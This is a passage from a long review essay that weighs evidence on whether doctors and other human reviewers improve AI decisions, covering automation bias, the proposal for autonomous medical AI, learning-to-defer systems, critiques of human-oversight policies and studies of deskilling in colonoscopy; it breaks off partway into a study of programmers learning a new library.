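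These radiologists do not seem to be alone in underweighting AI advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, also reports evidence of this automation neglect. The neglect may fade with experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. Patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may have become less careful.

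### Doctors and GPT-4, then and since

In a trial in late 2023, GPT-4 alone scored much higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors who used it (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). Fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients, and half could use GPT-4. Graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence for and against each one, and for sensible next steps. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%.

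The size of that gap is uncertain. The researchers ran GPT-4 only three times on each of the six cases, and the confidence interval for its advantage over doctors without it was 2 to 30 points. They had also refined their prompts in advance, while the doctors received no training in how to use GPT-4, so part of the gap may reflect skill at writing prompts. Goh and colleagues recommended such training, or ready-made prompts built into hospital software.

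Later studies have not consistently repeated the result. In the same team's trial on treatment decisions, doctors with GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-4 alone. In *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* (2025), Lam, Calvo Latorre and colleagues found that physicians' input improved the diagnoses of generative AI models in complex cases.

In another trial, doctors trusted an AI too much. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes an experiment in which Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult accurate advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors in three of six cases averaged 73.3%. The doctors in the 2023 trial apparently made too little use of good advice, so telling doctors to trust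 AI more, or less, would help one group and hurt the other.

### The proposal for autonomous medicine

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. They expect AI working alone to do these tasks better than doctors who use AI, and to be ready for some, perhaps much, medical work by 2030.

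The argument starts with a comparison of AI and unaided doctors. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises the evidence cited for it. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In a trial, patients with type 2 diabetes reached the right insulin dose in a median of 15 days when a voice-based AI adjusted it, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

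Second, the essay argues that a supervising doctor would worsen the performance of an AI that is better than the doctor. It relies on the meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues. It attributes the effect partly to algorithm aversion and partly to the prospect that doctors will lose skill as they rely on AI.

The first step is the stronger of the two. Most of the AI systems in these studies are already out of date, and newer ones are probably further ahead. But a machine's lead over unaided doctors does not show what a doctor's review would add to its answers. The evidence on that question is older and comes mostly from outside medicine. Emanuel and colleagues also treat old studies inconsistently. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that they dismiss a meta-analysis that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of its 83 studies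 used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet they cite the 2023 trial of GPT-4 to support their own case. They make an exception for radiology, where they think AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

Critics have also pointed to the authors' financial interests. Medical Economics reports that Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI healthcare company, and that Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, which invests in healthcare, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*. These interests are a reason to check how the authors selected their evidence, but they don't make the evidence wrong. Not all of them favour autonomous AI, either. In a later essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod Khosla discloses that he has invested in a company co-founded by his son, where doctors supervise AI assistants.

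### Written cases and real patients

Much of the evidence for autonomous AI comes from written cases or actors playing patients. The writer of a case has already chosen which facts to include, which is often the hardest part of a real consultation. The physician Robert Wachter agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when it is given well-chosen facts, and that doctors may then get in the way. But patients often don't know which of their symptoms matter. Wachter cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case to it than when it was given the written case.

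In Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied that the laypeople in the Oxford study were passing on someone else's symptoms and sometimes garbled them. One participant reported only a bad headache, when a real patient would have said it was the worst of their life. They also cited a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real visits, in which an AI questioned patients in an online chat and recommended treatment before they saw a doctor, who had access to the recommendation. Judges rated the AI's recommendations higher than the doctors'.

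That study is much closer to practice than a test on written cases, but its scope was narrow. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that the patients had simple complaints, mostly respiratory or urinary, and that the AI was not confident enough to make a recommendation in 21% of cases. The physicians who judged the recommendations were also not blinded. The study supports letting an AI handle some routine online visits if a doctor is available for the rest.

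Ranji adds in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that doing better on tasks such as choosing tests or following guidelines does not guarantee healthier patients, and asks for trials that measure patients' health directly.

### Dividing the work

An organisation can also divide the work so that AI decides only where it is the better judge. The radiology researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed this in a 2025 editorial. Rajpurkar says in a Radiological Society of North America news article, *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, that radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves".

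Rajpurkar and Topol describe three ways to divide work between radiologists and AI. AI can do the first part of a job, such as summarising the patient's records, before the radiologist interprets the scan. The radiologist can go first and leave the report to the AI. Or a department can divide the cases, so that AI clears normal scans alone and radiologists read the abnormal ones. The German breast-screening study gives some support to the last arrangement, because radiologists found very few cancers among the scans tagged as normal.

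Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided a task between the human and the AI in advance. The teams did slightly better than either partner alone (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

A department could divide cases by a simple rule, such as sending a radiologist every scan that the AI is unsure about. The weakness of this rule is that a scan that is hard for the AI may be just as hard for the radiologist. Computer scientists have therefore developed systems that learn to defer, meaning that they also estimate how well the human would do. Developers train such a system on past cases for which they have both the correct answer and an expert's answer. It learns to predict, from the features of a case, how likely the AI and the expert each are to be right. If all errors are equally serious, it passes the case to the expert when

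probability that the expert is right − cost of the expert's time > probability that the AI is right

The cost is on the same scale as the probabilities, so a cost of 0.02 means the expert must be at least two percentage points more likely than the AI to be right. Developers can train the AI's predictions at the same time, so that it becomes more accurate on the cases it will keep and less accurate on those it will pass on.

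Suppose that 800 of 1,000 cases are routine and 200 are unusual, and ignore the cost of the expert's time.

| Who decides | Accuracy on routine cases | Accuracy on unusual cases | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 98% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Expert | 94% | 85% | 92.2% |
| AI for routine cases, expert for unusual ones | 98% | 85% | 95.4% |

Dividing the cases between the expert and the AI is more accurate than using either alone, even though neither reviews the other's work and the expert reads only a fifth of the cases. The gain depends entirely on sorting the cases well. If the system sent the expert 200 cases at random, overall accuracy would be about 92.4%, no better than the AI alone.

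Dividing cases well between the expert and the system is difficult. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best possible division is computationally infeasible in general, so developers must approximate it. Campagner and colleagues also note that the method does not apply to traditional AI systems, which give an answer in every case. The system's estimates of the expert's accuracy can become outdated, since a radiologist who sees only unusual scans may get better or worse at reading them.

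### Who recognises the exception, and who answers for it

Meehl's broken-leg problem also applies to deferral, because a system can hand a case to a person only if something in its data marks the case as unusual. Breast-screening software, for example, may confidently clear the scan of a woman who has felt a lump, and no radiologist would then see it. Someone has to notice the facts the system lacks. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the clinical history contained such facts, and having it made radiologists more accurate.

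Advocates of autonomous AI can reply that the AI should be given the missing facts. An LLM can read the patient's records and ask her whether she has felt a lump. Each fact the AI gets this way removes a reason to involve an expert. That leaves the exceptions that nobody thought to record or ask about. Nobody knows how common these are, and researchers cannot find out from written cases.

Other objections do not depend on accuracy. The American Medical Association issued a framework in August 2026 that keeps physicians central to care. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the association's chief executive, John Whyte, questions whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine, and doubts that anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. Doctors have a professional interest in this position, as the investors do in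 theirs. Patients may also want a human doctor, but that preference could weaken if they learned that involving one made mistakes more likely.

In UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. They argue that choosing a treatment is different because it means deciding which risks a particular patient should take. The patient may have several illnesses, or may want something other than what the clinical trials measured. In such cases, they argue, departing from the "technically correct" answer is often good medicine, and someone must be accountable for that decision.

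This leaves room for an AI that diagnoses alone, as long as a doctor and the patient decide what to do next. It conflicts with Emanuel and colleagues mainly over prescribing and the care of chronic disease. Parsons and Rodman also write that a clinician's accountability is real only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision", a condition that many supervising doctors may fail to meet. By that standard, a doctor who approves an AI's treatment plan without thinking it through is not really accountable for it.

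## The case that human review is a weak safeguard

Sceptics of human oversight expect that people checking a machine that is usually right will often approve its decisions without thinking. They argue that reviewers stop few of the machine's errors, while their signatures make its decisions look safer than they are. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy paper from Georgetown University's CSET, warns that automation bias has already harmed users and bystanders, in cases ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. The experiments behind this view began in aviation.

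### Pilots and students with a fallible aid

By the late 1990s, computers in airliners planned routes, navigated and diagnosed faults. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of such aircraft fly simulated flights in which they could make both omission and commission errors. The researchers made some pilots more accountable for their performance than others, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the computer against other instruments more often, and they made fewer errors. Perhaps conscientious pilots are just more likely both to feel accountable and to check the computer carefully.

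When pilots explained their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" expected signs that had never appeared. A reviewer's sincere claim to have checked the evidence is therefore weak proof that they did.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that directly compared people with and without an aid on a simpler task. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid was right 88 times, failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

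| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the six that the aid failed to announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students without the aid almost never missed the six unannounced events, so the events were easy to see. Students with the aid missed two or three of them. Although the correct information was on the same screen, they also followed most of the aid's wrong instructions, and only one student followed none of them.

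Yet the aid improved performance overall, because it improved the students' responses to far more events than it worsened. The students added almost nothing as a safeguard. On average, they corrected 5.6 of the aid's 12 errors but responded wrongly, or not at all, to 5.0 of the 88 events it had handled correctly. Their final score was within a point of what the aid would have achieved acting alone.

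On average, the students estimated that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. People can evidently rely too much on a machine even when they underestimate its accuracy. Students who followed more of the wrong instructions were more likely to say that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task.

Adding a second reviewer did not reduce omission or commission errors in Skitka's test of 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. The second student also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties, so a colleague with nothing else to do might have helped more. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one made a significant difference. Students who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed an average of 2.6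 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

### Looking without taking in

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) proposed an explanation in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. A pilot has more to watch than anyone can take in at once, so if a machine handles one task reliably, it makes sense to attend to the others, especially when they are demanding. Each time nothing goes wrong, the pilot has another reason to check the machine a little less, and may be looking elsewhere when it fails.

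People can also look at the right information without taking it in. A pilot may glance at the correct gauge, expecting it to agree with the computer, and not notice that it doesn't. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are as prone to these lapses as novices and that practice alone does not prevent them. If they are right, a log showing that a radiologist opened a scan does not prove that the radiologist compared it with the machine's finding.

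Reviewers might instead notice the contrary evidence but decide that the machine is probably right. In that case, accurate figures on how often it is wrong could correct their misplaced trust. Such figures would help less if reviewers never noticed the evidence.

A recent eye-tracking study supports the first part of the attention account. Ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, for cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers were less likely to look at cancers the AI had missed, and looked at them for less time. The lack of a prompt therefore seems to have directed their attention away. Because the readers looked less, the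 study is weaker evidence that people look without taking in what they see. It was also small, and the researchers deliberately chose scans with many AI errors.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The best-known demonstration with experts is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen these ratings. The first ten ratings were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

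| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the catch rate. Very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many errors as inexperienced ones, but still let through more than half. They also departed from almost a fifth of the correct suggestions. Since the suggestions were right in 70% of the 40 test cases, overall accuracy works out at about 62% for the inexperienced group, 64% for the middle group and 71% for the very experienced group. Only the very experienced group did better than someone who copied every suggestion, by about one percentage point.

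The radiologists might have followed a human colleague just as readily. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. If the radiologists would have reacted the same way, the weakness is in how people handle any authoritative second opinion, and AI makes it matter more because it gives such an opinion on every case.

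### Physicians and a flawed chatbot

Errors planted in an LLM's advice also misled some of the 44 physicians in a Pakistani trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025). The physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's diagnostic recommendations.

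Physicians whose advice contained the errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, 14 points below the others after adjustment. They put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. But the advice was sound in three of their six cases. If they did as well as the others on those three, they put the correct diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with errors. That is much better than the radiologists did, although some of the physicians may have been right because they never looked at the advice.

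Physicians in the trial were still prone to error after the 20-hour course. All of them had taken it, so the trial cannot show whether the course helped. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning signal with 72 physicians.

Some physicians have proved harder to mislead. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which wrong AI advice with a convincing explanation did not reduce physicians' diagnostic accuracy. Medical students deferred to the advice more, and physicians with more clinical experience resisted it better. These findings agree with the radiologists' results on the value of experience, but conflict with the idea that experts in general cannot resist fluent AI advice. The difficulty of the cases probably matters a great deal, because doctors rely less on advice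 when they already know the answer.

### Learning that a system is wrong

A reviewer who misses individual errors might still notice, after enough patients, that a system is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with a total of 223 people who identified themselves as doctors on the survey platform Prolific. For each of 60 fictional patients with an invented disease, participants chose whether to give a new drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half "lowly sensitive".

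The labels were meaningless. The drug worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and had no effect in either group in the second. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
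| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "lowly sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, acting on the labels helped hide the mistake. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, simply because more of the first group got the drug. To see that the labels were wrong, participants had to compare treated patients across the two groups. Staff at a hospital that gives more care to the patients its software prioritises could miss the software's errors for the same reason.

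Participants in the second experiment had no such excuse, because 70% of patients recovered whatever the participants did. The participants still believed that the drug worked, and that it worked better for patients with the favourable label. Ratings close to 70 suggest that some of them judged the drug by how many treated patients recovered, without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway. That mistake is common with or without AI. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among members of the public in an earlier study, which did not present the labels as an AI's work.

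The experiments had no group without labels, so they cannot isolate the effect of believing that an AI produced the labels. Participants also knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to think the system was experimental. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it may have been sensible at first, but this is harder to defend after 60 patients.

Real clinicians may have even less chance to learn, because they see only a fraction of a system's results. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor who sees the alerts one patient at a time can dismiss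 the false ones, but cannot easily tell how many sepsis cases the system missed.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use, and draws on findings like these to argue that such policies are flawed. Many governments accept that an algorithm may be inaccurate or unfair but allow its use as long as an official can review or override its output. European law, for instance, requires human oversight of high-risk AI.

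Green argues that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. They follow bad recommendations, and the ones they override are often correct. Requiring human review nevertheless reassures the public, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system. It also lets the agency and the software's vendor blame the official who approved the decision when the system does harm.

Green therefore proposes that the agency justify the system before adopting it. The agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review that case and approve or reject it.

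This proposal demands more than a rule that someone must sign. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a reviewer can satisfy such a rule by countersigning recommendations without examining them. But Green's argument makes one claim about psychology and another about institutions, and the experiments bear only on the first. They support the claim that people are unreliable overseers, which is weaker than the claim that people cannot oversee. Studies of pilots or radiologists cannot show whether agencies adopt worse systems because a human will review the output, since that depends on how agencies behave.

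### Planted errors and missing comparisons

Researchers plant errors because real ones may be too rare to study in a short experiment. The AI suggestions were wrong in 30% of the test cases in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, and in half of the cases in the Pakistani trial. A hospital would be unlikely to keep using a system with error rates that high. The very experienced radiologists in the Dratsch study let through 54.5% of the errors, which at a 30% error rate means about 16 wrong ratings per 100 scans. If the system erred on 2% of scans, the same catch rate would mean about one wrong rating per 100.

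Reviewers may catch a larger or smaller share of errors in practice than in experiments. Participants who see an error every few cases have good reason to become suspicious, but if the attention account is right, people check less when errors are rare. On that reasoning, the experiments overstate how much harm reviewers let through and may also overstate how vigilant they are. Clinicians, however, have more at stake than participants and can often order another test or ask a colleague, so they may catch more.

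Some of the evidence comes from software in actual use. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites a study by Fenton and colleagues of an older generation of programs that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Radiologists were worse at telling women with cancer from women without cancer when they used the software. The chance that they would rate a random woman with cancer as more suspicious than a random woman without cancer was 87.1% with the software and 91.9% without the software. Because this measure reflects false alarms as well as missed cancers, it does not show that radiologists overlooked cancers the software had missed.

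In the other study, Povyakalo and colleagues found that such software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the weakest readers but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best. Skill does not always protect people from a machine's errors, and an average across readers can hide a serious decline among the experts a hospital would most want as reviewers.

Two of the most striking experiments also had no unaided group. Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Qazi and colleagues compared flawed advice with error-free advice, so the 14-point gap combines any harm done by the errors with the loss of the help that good advice would have given, and the trial cannot separate the two. If the physicians would have scored 73% unaided, the flawed set of recommendations left them no worse off than having none, but if they would have scored 80%,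 it lowered their score by almost seven points.

Skitka's first experiment and the eye-tracking study did include unaided people, and in both, people using the machine overlooked things they would have noticed without it. This makes them better evidence of actual harm, at least for omission errors.

### Weak review or none

Review that catches few errors can still be worthwhile, as long as reviewers correct more decisions than they spoil and their time could not be better spent elsewhere. If an institution is going to use a system anyway, the poor catch rates in these experiments are a reason to improve review or add other safeguards, but they alone don't justify abolishing it.

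Green's objection is about the earlier decision to adopt the system. An agency's caseworkers might wrongly decide 8% of benefit claims, and an algorithm 10%. The agency adopts the algorithm, expecting caseworkers to catch its mistakes. If they catch a fifth of the mistakes and introduce no new ones, the error rate is 8%, as before. If they also change one in a hundred correct decisions to a wrong one, it rises to 8.9%. That is lower than the algorithm's error rate without review, but higher than the agency's rate before it adopted the algorithm.

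To detect the problem, the agency would need to test the caseworkers alone, the algorithm alone and the two together on a sample of claims with independently established answers. Counting how often caseworkers override the algorithm would not reveal it.

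## The case that using AI erodes the skill that review depends on

Reviewers can also come to catch a smaller share of errors over time. People keep a skill by using it, and a machine that does most of the work gives them less practice. Bainbridge (1983) made this argument about operators of automated industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to an operator, who mostly watches the machinery and steps in when it fails. The operator must then diagnose the fault or control the process by hand. These are the hardest parts of the job, and the operator has little practice at them.

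Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced operators moved a plant's output smoothly to a new level with very few adjustments, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. Such skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored the plant for years may perform like a beginner. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies this argument to people who check LLM output.

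Something similar could happen to radiologists. If AI clears the normal scans, radiologists will see fewer of the ordinary cases from which they learn what normal looks like, but they will still have to judge the difficult ones.

### Losing a skill, never gaining it and learning the wrong thing

To detect deskilling, researchers have to measure how well the same experts perform without AI before and after a period of using it. Never-skilling is easier to overlook, because trainees may look competent for years while the software makes up for what they cannot do. To detect it, researchers have to compare people who trained with AI with people who trained without it, while both groups work unaided.

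People can also learn the machine's mistakes. A trainee whose software never marks a certain kind of flat growth may conclude that such growths are harmless, and keep ignoring them when the software is off. Doctors in experiments by Vinas and colleagues formed a false belief of this kind when they trusted a meaningless AI label, but it is unclear whether they would have applied it to patients without labels. This may be the most damaging of these effects for review, because the reviewer and the machine would then be wrong about the same cases.

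### Pilots and accountants

Research from before modern AI suggests that automation can weaken thinking skills more than manual ones. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested airline pilots in a simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental work that the automation usually did, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. The second result is more worrying for doctors and lawyers, because decision support mainly takes over mental work.

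*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the system, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The study shows that professionals can lose even everyday skills, but not how quickly.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

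The best-known evidence that AI deskills doctors comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. Nobody knows how many adenomas a doctor has missed, so hospitals use the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate also depends on the patients, since adenomas are more common in men and older people.

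*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marked possible growths on the screen during the examination. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, as part of a randomised trial of AI in screening. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, when the doctors were still getting used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

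| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy, which matters more for cancer, hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). Doctors found six cancers before and eight after, too few to compare.

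### Other explanations for the fall

Chance is unlikely to explain a fall of this size, but the patients may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists who had symptoms or other medical reasons for a colonoscopy, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients examined without AI were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

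In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) considers differences between the patients a major concern. Zhou also notes that the study does not make clear whether all the later patients without AI were randomly assigned to that group. If doctors or schedulers could influence who got AI, they could have sent the patients most likely to have adenomas to the AI days. The researchers also had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

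Workload is another possible cause. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that doctors with a busier schedule may have had less time or been more tired. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

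The detection rate with AI is a further reason for doubt. Doctors using AI after its introduction found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from the 28.4% that the same doctors had found without it a few months earlier. If the patients were alike and the AI helped at all, the doctors would have had to lose more skill than the AI could make up for. A simpler explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas, or that the doctors were busier and looked less carefully, with or without AI. The difference could also be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues instead conclude that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already deskilled.

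The results also differed between centres. The detection rate fell by 12.1 percentage points at the centre that started highest, at 39.7%, and by 8.4 points at the next highest. The published counts imply falls of only 0.8 and 3.8 points at the other two. Good doctors may have more skill to lose, but an unusually high rate over three months is also often partly luck and would tend to fall afterwards anyway, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge.

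Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but stopped using it fully. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors moved their eyes less while watching colonoscopies with AI. The distinction matters because a hospital could probably change a habit faster than it could retrain a doctor, though a patient whose adenoma is missed is harmed either way.

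### Longer studies in Japan and Norway

Researchers in Japan found no such decline over three years. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a centre that installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms, so the doctors kept working both with and without it. The researchers compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without it, matched for patient characteristics. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53.

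Okumura and colleagues tracked each group with a running total of how far its results were above or below an expected rate, which shows gradual change better than a single before-and-after comparison. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI arrived continued to improve when working without it. Those who had started below 25% neither improved nor declined.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the study, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors, and suggests that AI may have taught the better ones something. The study supports the first claim more strongly than the second, because good doctors might have improved over three years without AI and the study did not follow a group who never used it. The editorial notes that the study took place at a single centre and that the team included developers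 of the software. It also wrongly reports that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, when all the doctors in the Polish study were highly experienced.

A steady adenoma detection rate may also hide changes in what doctors find. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI than with it. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Distraction while the AI is on would not be a lasting loss of skill, but the finding is a reason not to judge skill by the adenoma detection rate alone.

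*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison in Norway that the researchers planned in advance. Thirteen doctors performed colonoscopies first without AI, then with it and then without it again, aiming for at least 100 in each phase. Six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven had performed between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted how often doctors found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more. This measure correlates with the adenoma detection rate and does not require a laboratory to examine the tissue.

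| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last, but when they adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors did about as well after AI as before it. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so their results are weak evidence individually. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed in any phase.

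This study is better evidence than the Polish one on whether doctors perform worse once they stop using AI, because it was prospective and ran for longer. It does not rule out a modest decline. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors' final rate runs from about 23% to 31%, and a fall of two to five points would be compatible with both studies. The phases also came in a fixed order, so other changes over time could have hidden an effect of AI.

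The Norwegian doctors knew in the last phase that they had permanently lost access to AI, whereas the Polish doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. If the Polish decline was real, it may have come from a habit of waiting for the software's marks, which carried over to days when the software was off. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Lenharo that researchers need more studies to confirm the Polish finding.

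### Programmers learning a new tool

The colonoscopy studies mostly concern skills that doctors already had. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what people learn when AI helps them with something new. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a Python programming library that none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which would write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which tested whether they understood Trio's concepts and could read and find errors in code that used it.

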